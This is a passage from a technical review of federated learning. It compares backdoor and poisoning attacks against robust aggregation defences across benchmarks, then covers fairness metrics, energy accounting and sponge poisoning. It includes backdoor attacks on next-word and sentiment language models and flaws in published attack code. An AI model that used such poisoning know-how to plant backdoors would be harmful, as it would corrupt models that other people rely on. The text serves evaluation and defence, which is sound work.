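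The testers told Multi-Krum how many attackers each round contained, which a real server would not know. It removed exactly that many updates, so it could not wrongly remove any in a round without attackers. Even so, only 26% of the updates it removed on FEMNIST under the fixed-patch attack were malicious, compared with 83% on CIFAR-10. DeepSight, which inspects the structure and outputs of each client's model, did much better on FEMNIST. It caught 94% of the malicious updates, and 58% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

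*BackFed* describes some defences more favourably in its text than its tables support. It calls Krum reliable against repeated attacks, but the edge-case backdoor succeeded 97% of the time under Krum on FEMNIST. It also says Multi-Krum reduced the edge-case attack's success rate to below 20% on CIFAR-10, but the table shows 35%.

### How much of IBA is poisoning

IBA, which trains a generator to produce its triggers, reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 under every defence in the table except the robust learning rate. But its triggers already fooled the model on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers poisoned it. Poisoning may therefore have added as little as 40 points, with the rest coming from the triggers acting as adversarial perturbations. This also explains how Multi-Krum could discard 82% of IBA's malicious updates without lowering the attack's success rate.

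Three of *BackFed*'s four developers also helped invent IBA, so its test of that attack is not fully independent. *BackFed* still criticises IBA because the attack's clients keep training the trigger generator until it works well enough, which could delay a round.

### Bugs in published attack code

The *BackFed* developers reviewed the official code of the attacks they tested and found errors that made several look stronger than they are:

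- Most of the attacks added the trigger *after* normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before they enter the network. A real attacker has to put the trigger in the original picture.
- A3FL allowed values from −2 to 2 in poisoned images where real inputs run from 0 to 1, so its trigger could use colours that no picture contains. Fixing this weakened the attack significantly, although A3FL still reached 97% against a plain average in the benchmark.
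- 3DFed, an attack designed to slip past detectors, miscalculated distances in its copy of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight worse at spotting malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so its score could reflect memorised examples.

The developers give no before-and-after figures for these fixes, so it is hard to know how much to discount each published result. The ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed* adds that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a server could defeat them by enforcing a deadline.

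### Where the two benchmarks agree and conflict

Both benchmarks found DBA's split trigger weaker than an ordinary one, contrary to the original paper. *BackFed* attributes this to random sampling, and reports that DBA improved when the attackers took part in the same rounds. Sampling can't be the whole reason, because every attacker in FLPoison takes part in every round, and DBA still trailed the fixed patch by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on MNIST. Both sets of results fit better with Lian and colleagues' finding that much of DBA's original advantage came from having four attackers instead of one.

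Norm clipping also did little against repeated backdoors in the benchmarks. In FLPoison, it lowered their average success rate by 1 percentage point on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, it lowered the fixed patch's success rate from 58% to 49% on CIFAR-10 and made no real difference on FEMNIST. It did stop the single-round attack on both BackFed datasets.

Neurotoxin does worse in both benchmarks than in its own paper. *BackFed* traces this to a hidden assumption that all attackers train on the same data. When they hold different data, they hide the backdoor in different parameters, and honest clients' training then overwrites more of it.

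The benchmarks disagree most about FLAME, which Zhang and colleagues rate as the best defence against targeted attacks in FLPoison. In *BackFed*, the fixed patch succeeded 84% of the time under FLAME, more often than with no defence. Attackers made up about 10% of clients, but only 4% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, so filtering raised the attackers' share of the remaining updates. With ten sampled clients and skewed data, an honest client's update can easily look like an outlier. In FLPoison, the filter had at least 20 clients and a steady group of attackers to separate from the rest. FLPoison's average for FLAME also includes two attacks that hardly ever worked on CIFAR-10, so the gap between the two benchmarks' figures may overstate the difference in FLAME's performance. The *BackFed* result is more relevant to operators with small rounds and dissimilar clients.

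Neither benchmark reports how much results vary between repeated runs, so a gap of a few points in any of these tables may be due to chance. Both also test attacks on CIFAR-10 models that reach at most about 75% accuracy, well below what good training achieves.

### Graphs and language

*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu) extends this kind of comparison to networks that learn from graphs, such as molecules or social networks, and tests 1,725 configurations on 13 datasets. It varies factors such as the trigger's size and position and how much the attackers' local graphs overlap.

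Language tasks have had much less attention. *BackFed* includes next-word prediction on Reddit posts and sentiment analysis of tweets, with the data divided by author. The attackers controlled 10% of clients, poisoned all of their data and used model replacement for 200 rounds. The attack success rate stayed above 95% on both tasks and remained there after 200 further rounds of honest training. The sentiment model lost a little over 3 points of ordinary accuracy when the attack began but gradually recovered, so an operator would have had only a short time to notice the drop. These runs included no defence, though a limit on update size might well have stopped the attack, because model replacement relies on scaled updates.

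## Measuring fairness under attack and defence

A defence can keep average accuracy high and still leave one hospital with a model that barely works for its patients. Only results for each client reveal this, and Khan and colleagues found such results in just 4% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed.

### Four meanings of fairness

*Fairness in Federated Learning: Fairness for Whom?* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers and sorts their definitions of fairness into four kinds. Performance fairness means the model is about equally accurate for every client. Group fairness means it treats demographic groups, such as men and women, alike regardless of client. Participation fairness gives every client a chance to contribute to training, and collaborative fairness rewards clients in proportion to what they contribute. Other surveys divide fairness more finely. For example, *Federated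 Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2025) lists seven notions, three of which concern how the system pays its clients.

These goals can conflict. Some collaborative schemes deliberately give a worse model to clients that contribute little. Such a scheme is fair by its own definition, but if a hospital contributes little because it has few patients, those patients get worse diagnoses. Taik and colleagues argue that these schemes mainly protect the system against free riders and have more in common with security than with fairness.

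### Formulas and a worked example

Let $a_i$ be the model's accuracy on the test data of honest client $i$, and $\bar a$ the mean over the $n$ honest clients. The usual measure of performance fairness is the variance across clients, or its square root, the standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2$$

Worst-decile accuracy is the mean over the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. With the clients sorted from lowest to highest and $k = \lceil n/10\rceil$, it is

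$$W_{10} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)}$$

Suppose one model has 80% accuracy for each of ten clients, and another has 86% for nine clients and 26% for the tenth. Both have a mean accuracy of 80%, but their standard deviations are 0 and 18 points, and their worst-decile accuracies are 80% and 26%. Jain's index, another measure in the survey by Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2025), *Fairness in Federated Learning*, divides the square of the sum of $n$ values by $n$ times the sum of their squares. It falls only from 1 to 0.95 here, so it is a poor way to detect one badly served client.

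Small client test sets make a model look less fair than it is. If the true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 clients and each client has 50 test examples, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5.7 points in measured accuracy across clients and a worst-decile accuracy of about 70%. The tester should therefore state how many test examples each client has and compare the same clients with and without the attack.

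For group fairness, let $\hat y$ be the model's prediction, $y$ the correct label and $g$ the person's group. The equal opportunity gap is

$$\left|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid g=0,\ y=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid g=1,\ y=1)\right|$$

In a diagnostic model, the equal opportunity gap compares the share of sick patients that the model identifies in each group. The statistical parity gap drops the condition $y=1$ and compares the share of all patients that the model classifies as sick. If a disease is more common in one group, a perfect model has a statistical parity gap but no equal opportunity gap.

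### What overall accuracy hides

Khan and colleagues used trimmed mean to train a model on handwriting from 300 people in FEMNIST, 60 of whom were malicious in the attacked run. Without an attack, the accuracies for individual writers clustered around the overall 82%. Under attack, overall accuracy fell to 66%, and most writers were below that. Repairing the model with FedRecover raised overall accuracy to 74%, but most writers were again below it.

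Overall accuracy also hides damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class except one, then ran Fang's attack against trimmed mean:

| Data | Overall, no attack | Overall, attacked | Mean per class, no attack | Mean per class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71% | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| One class ten times as common | 68% | 48% | 52% | 27% |

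The attack did less harm to overall accuracy on the imbalanced data because the common class, whose accuracy fell from 86% to 64%, raised the average. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 48% to about 23%. If those classes belong mostly to a few clients, the model has lost most of its value for those clients.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

A rule that compares updates can measure how unusual an update is, but it can't identify the reason. In the earlier seven-client example, the median removed the influence of both the attackers and the honest client that sent 3.0. Huang and colleagues conclude that defences based on distance between updates are not applicable when clients' data is heterogeneous. Experiments on real hospital data show more mixed results.

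Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on medical datasets already divided between four or six institutions or regions. One dataset covers heart disease at four hospitals, and another skin lesions at six centres. Malkani compared each hospital's influence on the model with an equal share.

On both datasets, the median reduced the influence of the hospital with the most unusual updates, whatever its size. On the heart data, this was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients, which got about half of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images but also got about half of an equal share, while the smallest centre got more than its share.

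Losing influence did not always reduce accuracy. These results are from tests without attackers, although the rules were set to tolerate one attacker. The skin figures are averages across lesion classes.

| Rule | Heart: average | Heart: worst hospital | Skin: average | Skin: worst centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9% | 66.6% | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Median | 72.8% | 69.8% | 44.3% | 37.1% |
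| Geometric median | 70.1% | 65.8% | 44.2% | 37.8% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Plain average, weighted by data | 74.3% | 63.0% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Median, weighted by data | 73.8% | 58.8% | 48.9% | 33.5% |

The median improved results for the worst-served hospital on the heart data but worsened them for the worst-served centre on the skin data. Centred clipping did almost no harm on either dataset, so Huang and colleagues' conclusion is too sweeping. The weighted median gave the worst-served site its poorest results on both. On the skin data, one of the six centres holds more than half the weight, so the weighted median always equals that centre's update.

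Malkani also trained models without one hospital and tested them on that hospital's own patients. Accuracy was up to 34 points lower on the heart data and 42 points lower on the skin data. Malkani presents this drop as what a hospital loses by staying out, although such a hospital could train its own model. The drop better describes what an honest hospital loses when a defence rejects its updates throughout training but still sends it the model.

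An attack can add to the harm. Malkani used a version of ALIE that shifts each parameter by one standard deviation, because the usual formula gave no shift with so few clients. On the heart data, the attack barely changed the worst honest hospital's accuracy under plain averaging but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median, and most of that drop did not show in average accuracy.

When a large hospital turns malicious, the model also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate this loss from the effect of the attack, Malkani compared each attacked run with one in which the attacker was absent. When the hospital with 41% of the heart data attacked, the median lost about 19 points, all because the honest data was missing. Without this comparison, the tester would have blamed the defence for the drop.

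These experiments used simple linear models, and some of the test sets were tiny. Switzerland had 16 test patients, so each one accounts for about 6 percentage points of its accuracy. Malkani's margins of error reflect variation between random seeds, not the uncertainty from having so few patients.

Defences against backdoors can have similar side effects. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021) tests the robust learning rate, which reverses updates to parameters on which clients disagree. It measures the gap in accuracy between the model's best and worst classes, with one attacker among ten clients. On CIFAR-10 with skewed data ($\alpha=0.25$), the defence cut the backdoor's success rate from 91% to 30%. It also lowered accuracy from 72% to 57% and widened the gap from 57 to 90 points, so the model got at least one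 class wrong more than 90% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST with milder skew ($\alpha=0.5$), the gap did not change. The paper does not test the defence without an attacker, so its results do not show how much the defence would widen the gap in normal use.

### When fairness makes honest updates larger

The conflict is sharper if the system deliberately favours badly served clients. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to a power $q$:

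$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

With $q=1$, a client whose loss $F_i$ is four times another client's multiplies its update by a factor four times as large. A server that rejects large updates will then tend to reject those from the clients the method is meant to help.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often this happens. They sampled ten honest clients per round, added four attackers and ran seven attacks on four datasets. For each defence, they recorded the share of malicious updates it rejected and the share it rejected among the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss:

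| Defence | High-loss honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, which filters by size | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| BOBA, which checks whether an update looks like a mixture of classes | 0–6% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 86–99.8% |

The ranges span the datasets. H-nobs rejected 92% of the high-loss honest updates under its worst attack on MNIST. BOBA looks fair mainly because it rejects so few updates.

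FUSE, the paper's own defence, uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out which updates honest training could have produced. It first rejects updates whose estimated scale is far above the median, whatever their direction, and then those that fit honest training least well. FUSE can therefore accept a moderately large update if its direction is plausible. FUSE failed against ALIE on a set of news articles, where it rejected none of the attackers' updates but 68% of the high-loss honest ones. An attack designed against FUSE also lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82% without an attack to 66%.

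FUSE always rejects one update per assumed attacker. In a single run on MNIST, the assumed number of attackers stayed at four while the true number fell to zero. Accuracy stayed stable, but the share of their intended influence that high-loss clients kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case. Assuming too many attackers can therefore reduce fairness without a visible drop in accuracy.

### Attacks on fairness itself

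An attacker can also try to make the model unfair without changing its accuracy. A bank's rival might do this to expose the bank to a discrimination claim. Meerza and Liu (2024) designed EAB-FL, a model poisoning attack, to increase the model's bias.

*Fairis* (2026) argues that Krum, the median and trimmed mean miss such attacks because the malicious updates keep accuracy close to normal and so resemble honest ones. That does not quite follow, since two updates can give the same accuracy and still be far apart. But none of these rules measures how the model treats different groups, so they have no other way to detect an attacker whose updates do stay close to the honest ones.

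In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined an attack on fairness with an attack on accuracy. The fairness attack swaps the group labels in the attacker's training data, which can work only if training uses those labels. The accuracy attack is inner product manipulation (IPM). In the split version, some malicious clients carry out the fairness attack and the others carry out IPM.

The table shows results on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. In these experiments, 20% of clients are malicious and the data split is the more skewed of two. Each cell gives accuracy, then the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, between African-American defendants and others.

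| Defence | No attack | Labels swapped | IPM | Split attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.5%, 15.2 | 64.9%, 40.9 | 53.3%, 2.1 | 54.6%, 3.4 |
| Median | 65.7%, 19.4 | 65.4%, 13.9 | 65.4%, 26.2 | 65.3%, 25.8 |
| FLTrust | 64.6%, 20.0 | 63.6%, 19.6 | 64.6%, 24.0 | 63.2%, 21.7 |
| GuardFed | 66.1%, 4.7 | 65.2%, 0.4 | 65.6%, 5.5 | 65.8%, 5.5 |

Under plain averaging, swapping the labels widened the gap from 15 to 41 points but lowered accuracy by less than a point, so a tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the attack.

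Under plain averaging, the models with the smallest gaps between groups hardly work. A model that guesses at random treats both groups equally badly, so its gap is close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore count a gap on COMPAS only if accuracy exceeds 60%. The variance in accuracy across clients can mislead in the same way, because it is also zero if an attack reduces every client to 10% accuracy.

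Under the median and FLTrust, IPM alone widened the gap at least as much as the split attack did, so an ordinary attack on accuracy can harm fairness without being designed to. Swapping the labels even narrowed the gap under the median and GuardFed, which suggests that changes of about 5 points may be noise.

GuardFed multiplies a trust score like FLTrust's by a penalty for the group gap that the client's model shows on the server's data:

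$$\mathrm{Trust}_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_s)\big)\,e^{-\tau\,\mathrm{gap}_i}$$

Here $g_s$ is the server's own update and $\tau$ sets how heavily a gap counts. The server averages only clients whose score exceeds a threshold. To compute the scores, it needs clean data with group labels; in the experiments it held 1% of the original training data and generated four times as much synthetic data from it. The score could also exclude an honest hospital that treats mostly one group, because a model trained on its patients may show a large gap.

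### Ditto

Giving clients different models avoids part of the conflict. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed Ditto as a method that is both fair and robust. The clients train a global model $w$ as usual, and each client also trains a personal model $v_k$ that a penalty keeps close to the global one:

$$\min_{v_k}\ F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w\rVert^2$$

$F_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s own data. With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it uses the global model. A client can move away from a global model that fits its unusual data poorly, which should make accuracy more even across clients. A client can also move away from a poisoned global model.

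Suppose a model has one parameter and the client's loss is $\frac12(v-3)^2$, so its own best value is 3. If the global value is 1, the personal value is 2.8 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 2 with $\lambda=1$. If an attacker moves the global value to −5, the personal values become 2.3 and −1. A small $\lambda$ protects the client better, but the client also loses most of what it could learn from others. A small $\lambda$ is therefore a poor choice for a client with little data, which needs the global model most.

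Khan and colleagues cite Ditto as a defence tested with label flipping, one of the simple attacks they warn against relying on. A convincing test would use stronger attacks and compare Ditto with clients that train only on their own data, without the server, since attackers cannot poison local training through the server. It should also check whether any backdoor trigger works on the personal models, because Ditto's penalty keeps them close to the poisoned global model and a client's clean data may contain nothing that corrects the backdoor.

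### Group gaps that the server cannot see

Computing the gap requires group labels, all of which the tester has in a simulation but which the server in a real system usually cannot access. Collecting them would weaken the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Mukhtiar and colleagues also cite evidence that making a model fairer can itself increase the privacy risk for disadvantaged groups.

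Asking each client for its own gap does not solve the problem. Suppose the model finds 90% of sick patients in both groups at one hospital, and 60% in both groups at the other. Each hospital reports a gap of zero. If 90% of the first group's sick patients attend the first hospital, and 90% of the second group's attend the second, the model finds 87% of cases in the first group and 63% in the second, an overall gap of 24 points.

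Clients can instead report how many sick patients they have in each group and how many of those the model found. The server needs only the totals, so secure aggregation can hide each hospital's numbers. Small totals may still reveal something about individuals, and adding noise to protect those individuals makes the measured gap less certain. A malicious client can report false counts. Using data with group labels on the server, as in GuardFed, avoids relying on clients' counts, but the data may not resemble the clients' patients.

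### Simulated clients and real people

Most fairness experiments involve no disadvantaged people. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for. Many cited hospitals or banks as motivation, then divided MNIST or CIFAR-10 among simulated clients and used a rare class to represent a disadvantaged group. Of 26 papers on collaborative fairness, only one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

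They also object that researchers often fail to say whom a method protects. A hospital is a client, but its patients bear the consequences of a bad model. If several banks train a fraud detector together, the detector may be equally accurate for every bank and still wrongly flag members of one ethnic group more often than others at all of them.

Wrongly identifying a client as malicious affects more than accuracy, because the client may also lose its reputation, payments and place in later projects. Taik and colleagues therefore ask developers to weigh the harm of excluding an honest client against the risk of missing an attacker. The balance depends on the system. A phone whose update the server drops in one round loses almost nothing, but a hospital that a detector removes permanently may lose a model that works for its patients.

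## Measuring energy, communication and computation

When a server discards a phone's update, the phone has already used energy to compute and send it. A tester measuring the resources a defence uses therefore has to count what the clients use as well as what the server uses.

### The accounting

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. One watt for one hour is 1 watt-hour (Wh), or 3,600 joules (J). The energy of a training run is

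$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{k\in S_t}\left(P_k\,\tau_k + E_k^{\text{net}}\right) + E_{\text{server}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $S_t$ the set of clients in round $t$. Client $k$ draws power $P_k$ while it trains for a time $\tau_k$, and $E_k^{\text{net}}$ is the energy for moving the model to the client and back. Qiu, Parcollet and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look into the Carbon Footprint of Federated Learning*, estimate the network term from the model's size $S$ in megabits and the download and upload speeds $D$ and $U$:

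$$E^{\text{net}} = S\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{U}\right)(P_{\text{router}}+P_{\text{idle}})$$

where $P_{\text{router}}$ is the router's power and $P_{\text{idle}}$ is what the client draws while it waits for the transfer.

Carbon emissions equal the energy used times the carbon intensity of the local grid. They are measured in CO2e, which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Qiu and colleagues used intensities of 0.656 kg per kWh for Australia, 0.281 for the United Kingdom and 0.054 for France. *Assessing the Sustainability and Trustworthiness of Federated Learning Models*, by Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, gives a range from 0.020 in Lesotho to 0.795 in Botswana. The same run can emit about 40 times as much in one country as in another, so a comparison of two defences should use energy or assume the same carbon intensity for both.

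### A worked example

Suppose a 40 MB model trains for 500 rounds with 100 clients per round. Each client downloads and uploads the model once per round, so the run involves 50,000 downloads and 50,000 uploads, which total 4 TB.

If a client draws 5 watts for 60 seconds, it uses 300 J per visit, and all the visits together use about 4.2 kWh. If the network runs at 100 megabits per second down and 20 up, and the router and waiting phone together draw 12 watts, each visit's transfer takes 19 seconds and uses 230 J, which adds 3.2 kWh in total. (The UK results of Qiu and colleagues imply about 190 J for a model of similar size.) Excluding the server, the total is 7.4 kWh, which emits 2.1 kg of CO2e on the British grid and 0.4 kg on the French one.

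Adversarial training increases computation but leaves traffic at 4 TB. With seven-step PGD, the client runs seven forward and backward passes on each batch to find the perturbation and an eighth to train on the perturbed batch. This raises the energy used for computation eightfold, to about 33 kWh. The total rises fivefold, to 36.5 kWh, because the energy used for communication does not change.

### What the main studies measured

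Qiu and colleagues ran local training on two small Nvidia boards and measured power draws of 2.4 to 9.8 watts with the boards' own monitoring tool. To calculate energy use, they multiplied the power by the training time, the clients per round and the rounds needed to reach a target accuracy. To reach 70% on skewed CIFAR-10 data, FedAvg used 30 Wh for computation on the boards, compared with 2.7 Wh for central training on a data-centre GPU. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, FedAvg used 2,901 Wh and central training used 971 Wh.

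Communication made up between 0.7% and 96% of emissions, so measuring only computation can lead to choosing a setting with higher total emissions. With FedAdam, a variant of FedAvg that adapts the server's steps, training on CIFAR-10 used about 19 Wh of computation with one local pass per round and about 42 Wh with five. But training with one pass needed 1,800 rounds instead of 800, and it emitted 273 g in the UK, compared with 131 g for five passes.

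In *Green Federated Learning*, Yousefpour, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied a production system at Meta. They trained a next-word model on users' phones hundreds of times with different settings, using public Reddit comments in place of private text. Client computation caused 46–50% of carbon emissions, uploads 27–29%, downloads 22–24% and the server 1–2%. A run emitted 5 to 20 kg, and they expect about ten times as much for a model trained to full production quality.

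Emissions were almost proportional to the number of rounds times the number of clients training at once. Using ten times as many simultaneous clients shortened training only by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so emissions rose five- to sevenfold. Emissions differed by up to 200 times between settings that reached similar accuracy. A carefully tuned defence could therefore produce lower emissions than badly tuned plain averaging because of the tuning alone.

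Even this study estimated energy rather than measuring it directly. The phones logged how long they spent training and transferring data, and Yousefpour and colleagues multiplied those times by the power figures that manufacturers publish for each phone model. These figures were available for 210 models, which covered about a fifth of the participating devices. Neither study included attackers or Byzantine-robust defences, so any estimate of the resources a defence would use at this scale is an extrapolation.

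### Recent work on real devices

Several newer projects measure power directly. *EFFEKT* (2026) trained on six Raspberry Pi computers and six Nvidia boards, with each group on a smart plug that a script read every second. A full run with two clients active at a time used about 3.5 kWh, 2 by the Raspberry Pis and 1.5 by the Nvidia boards. Smart plugs have the advantage of including the energy that devices use while idle between rounds. The paper also reports that the Nvidia group drew more power on average (3.3 watts against 2.1), which is consistent with its lower total only if the averages cover different periods.

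*RELIEF* (2026) sampled power every 100 milliseconds using sensors on two Nvidia boards, and separated the energy used for training, communication and waiting. The faster board had to wait for the slower one in every round, and the formula above leaves out the energy used while waiting. *Demo* (2025) describes a testbed for decentralised training with USB power meters.

*Towards Sustainable Federated Learning via Carbon-Aware Client Selection* (2026) measured the charge used by local training on three Google Pixel models and multiplied it by the battery voltage to get energy. One milliampere-hour at 3.87 volts is about 14 J. The experiments then assigned each simulated client the measurement for its phone model. This is a reasonable compromise when measuring a thousand phones is impractical, but it hides differences between old and new batteries.

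### Why a GPU server cannot stand in for phones

Most researchers simulate all the clients on one machine. *An Energy and Carbon Footprint Analysis of Distributed and Federated Learning* (2022), for example, reports running its virtual devices as threads on a single computer and calculating energy afterwards from the number of rounds and assumed energy figures. Such a simulation can count rounds and bytes correctly, but a power meter on the server would measure the server's processor rather than a phone's, and would miss the effects of radio use, waiting and the slowdown when a phone gets hot.

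A fixed conversion factor cannot correct a GPU energy reading either, because the ratio of device energy to GPU energy varies with the workload. The power and times that Qiu and colleagues report imply that one pass over all the data on Tegra X2 boards used 70% as much energy as on the GPU for ImageNet, 39% as much for CIFAR-10 and 14% as much for a small speech model. The tester therefore needs to run the actual model on at least one real device of each type.

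Formulas for device power carry their own assumptions. The dynamic power of a processor, the part that depends on its workload, is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the effective capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Phones seldom reveal the voltage, so many energy-aware methods assume that it rises in proportion to frequency and use $P=\epsilon f^3$ with a constant $\epsilon$. *A Methodology to Assess Power Modeling in Energy-Aware Federated Learning* (2026) checked both formulas on two Android phones. The one with voltage stayed within about 5% of the measured power in the main comparison, while the cubic one overestimated it by up to 959%.

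That last figure depends on how the paper fitted $\epsilon$. It averaged the values at the lowest and highest frequencies, then tested the result at the same two points. Fitting $\epsilon$ at the highest frequency alone would have removed the error there. The phones that Yousefpour and colleagues profiled trained at their highest frequency, so the cubic formula can work if the tester calibrates it for that frequency, but it fails when one constant has to cover every frequency.

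Bad estimates can also change the training. AnycostFL shrinks the model to fit each device's energy budget, and overestimated power made it shrink the model too much. According to the same paper, it then needed over 5,000 J instead of about 1,000 J to reach 80% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, although the saving given in the abstract is only 1.4 times.

Prediction from a small sample of measurements looks more promising. *Federated Learning within Global Energy Budget over Heterogeneous Edge Accelerators* (2025) profiled 90 of the thousands of power settings on Nvidia boards and predicted power to within about 7% and time to within about 9%. If both errors were in the same direction, the energy estimate would be off by about 17%, which is too much to distinguish two defences whose energy use differs by 10%.

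Energy rankings compiled from other papers' results deserve less trust. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (Aribe and Cagande, 2026) rates FedAvg the most energy-efficient of five algorithms, using published figures "in watts or estimated device power usage". Watts measure power rather than energy, and an algorithm that runs twice as long at the same power uses twice the energy.

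### What defences cost the server

In the worked example, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates per round, each with ten million parameters. At three operations per parameter and 100 billion operations per second, this takes 1.5 seconds. A 200-watt server would use 0.04 kWh over the whole run, or 1% of the energy the clients use for computation. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. With 6,500 phones per round, as in Gboard's training, the same server would need 1.8 hours per round and use 65% as much energy as the phones.

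Growth rates can be misleading for small rounds. *SpectralKrum* (2025) measured 7 milliseconds per round for Krum, 29 for the coordinate-wise median and 76 for the geometric median, although Krum has the worst growth rate of the three. All three times are negligible compared with a minute of training on every client.

Hiding the updates from the server changes how robust rules rank by overhead. *PRoVeFL* (2026) runs these rules across several servers, none of which sees an individual update. In this design, the trimmed mean scales as badly as Krum. The overhead of both grows with the square of the number of clients because both compare every pair of hidden updates. The overhead of FLTrust and of limiting update size grows only in proportion to the number of clients, so an operator who wants both privacy and robustness has a practical reason to prefer those two.

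Storage matters most for repair. In the MNIST run by Khan and colleagues, with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, FedRecover stored roughly 200 GB, or about 1 MB per update. The 40 MB model in the example would need 2 TB.

### What defences cost clients

Most aggregation rules add no work to a client's round, but they can waste the work clients do. If Multi-Krum is configured for 20 attackers among 100 clients and there are none, it discards 20 honest updates every round. Over the run, this wastes 0.8 kWh of computation and 0.8 TB of traffic. Slower convergence has a larger effect. If a defence needs 650 rounds instead of 500 to reach the same accuracy, clients use 30% more energy, communication and computation. The number of rounds can grow by much more than this. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Qiu and colleagues, skewed data raised the rounds FedAvg needed with five local passes from 180 to 580. A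 tester should therefore record the rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy, as well as the accuracy after a fixed number of rounds.

This table applies the example to the main kinds of defence:

| Defence | Extra cost for the server | Extra cost for clients |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit, median, trimmed mean | Very small | None, unless training needs more rounds |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | 0.04 kWh | The same |
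| FLTrust | About one client's training per round | The same |
| FLDetector | Storage for recent updates | All rounds before a detection, because training restarts |
| FedRecover | 2 TB of storage | About 70 more rounds, with the settings used earlier |
| Ditto | None | About twice the computation, for the personal model |
| Seven-step adversarial training | None | 29 kWh |

The energy and communication needed to train an ensemble depend on how the server groups clients. Fifty models that each train with 100 clients per round would use 208 kWh for client computation and transfer 200 TB. If the server instead splits the same 100 clients among the 50 models, training uses no more energy or communication than before, but each model learns from only two clients per round and will probably need more rounds. In either case, a phone that makes its own predictions must store 2 GB of models and run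 all 50 on every input.

Robust training is the clearest case of a defence that requires extra computation on the device. In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) found that three robust training methods used 1.9, 2.9 and 5.7 times the energy of FedAvg on a small Nvidia board. These methods protect against noise, blur and bad weather in images, not against an attacker, but they also work by adding computation to each batch. The third needed three times as many operations as FedAvg but took 21 times as long, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to energy, and the 33 kWh in the example could be quite inaccurate.

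Phones usually train while charging, so time may be a tighter limit than the battery. Eight passes turn one minute of training into eight, and Meta's system drops any client that takes longer than four minutes. A phone running on its battery would use 0.67 Wh per round, about 4% of a 15 Wh battery, instead of 0.08 Wh. Bekdache and Shanbhag avoid the extra computation on clients by moving the robust training to the server, which uses public images.

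### Attacks that raise energy use

An attacker can waste energy by making training take longer. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack that identifies the type of model from wireless traffic and then slows the network. It delayed convergence of an image model by 109% when it targeted one client in synchronous training, and by 319% when it targeted several in asynchronous training. For a recurrent network, the delays were about 20%. The experiments measured time, and energy use probably rose by less, because a client uses less power while waiting than while training. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) also covers poisoned training samples that slow learning because they carry little usable information.

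A second kind of attack makes the finished model expensive to run. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and in a typical network many neurons output zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, train the model to be accurate while keeping as many neurons active as possible. For a layer with outputs $\phi_j$, they maximise

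$$\sum_j \frac{\phi_j^2}{\phi_j^2+\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is small, each term is close to 1 if its output is clearly non-zero, so the sum roughly counts the active neurons. Altering 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy per prediction by 12% to 57% on a simulated chip. Accuracy mostly held, and in the worst case for energy it rose from 77% to 80%.

The attack can only cancel the saving from skipped zeros, which limits how much energy it can add. In that worst case, the clean model used 63% of the energy it would have needed without skipping, so no attack of this kind could have increased its energy use by more than about 60%. The attack wouldn't increase energy use on a processor that doesn't skip zeros.

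Cinà and colleagues name federated learning as a setting for the attack but trained their models centrally. Averaging with honest clients' updates might dilute the effect, as it does for an unscaled backdoor. But none of the usual aggregation rules checks how many neurons fire, and an accuracy test would miss the attack. A tester can easily look for it by comparing the share of non-zero neuron outputs in models trained with and without the attackers. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) proposes pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, to reduce the extra energy consumption.

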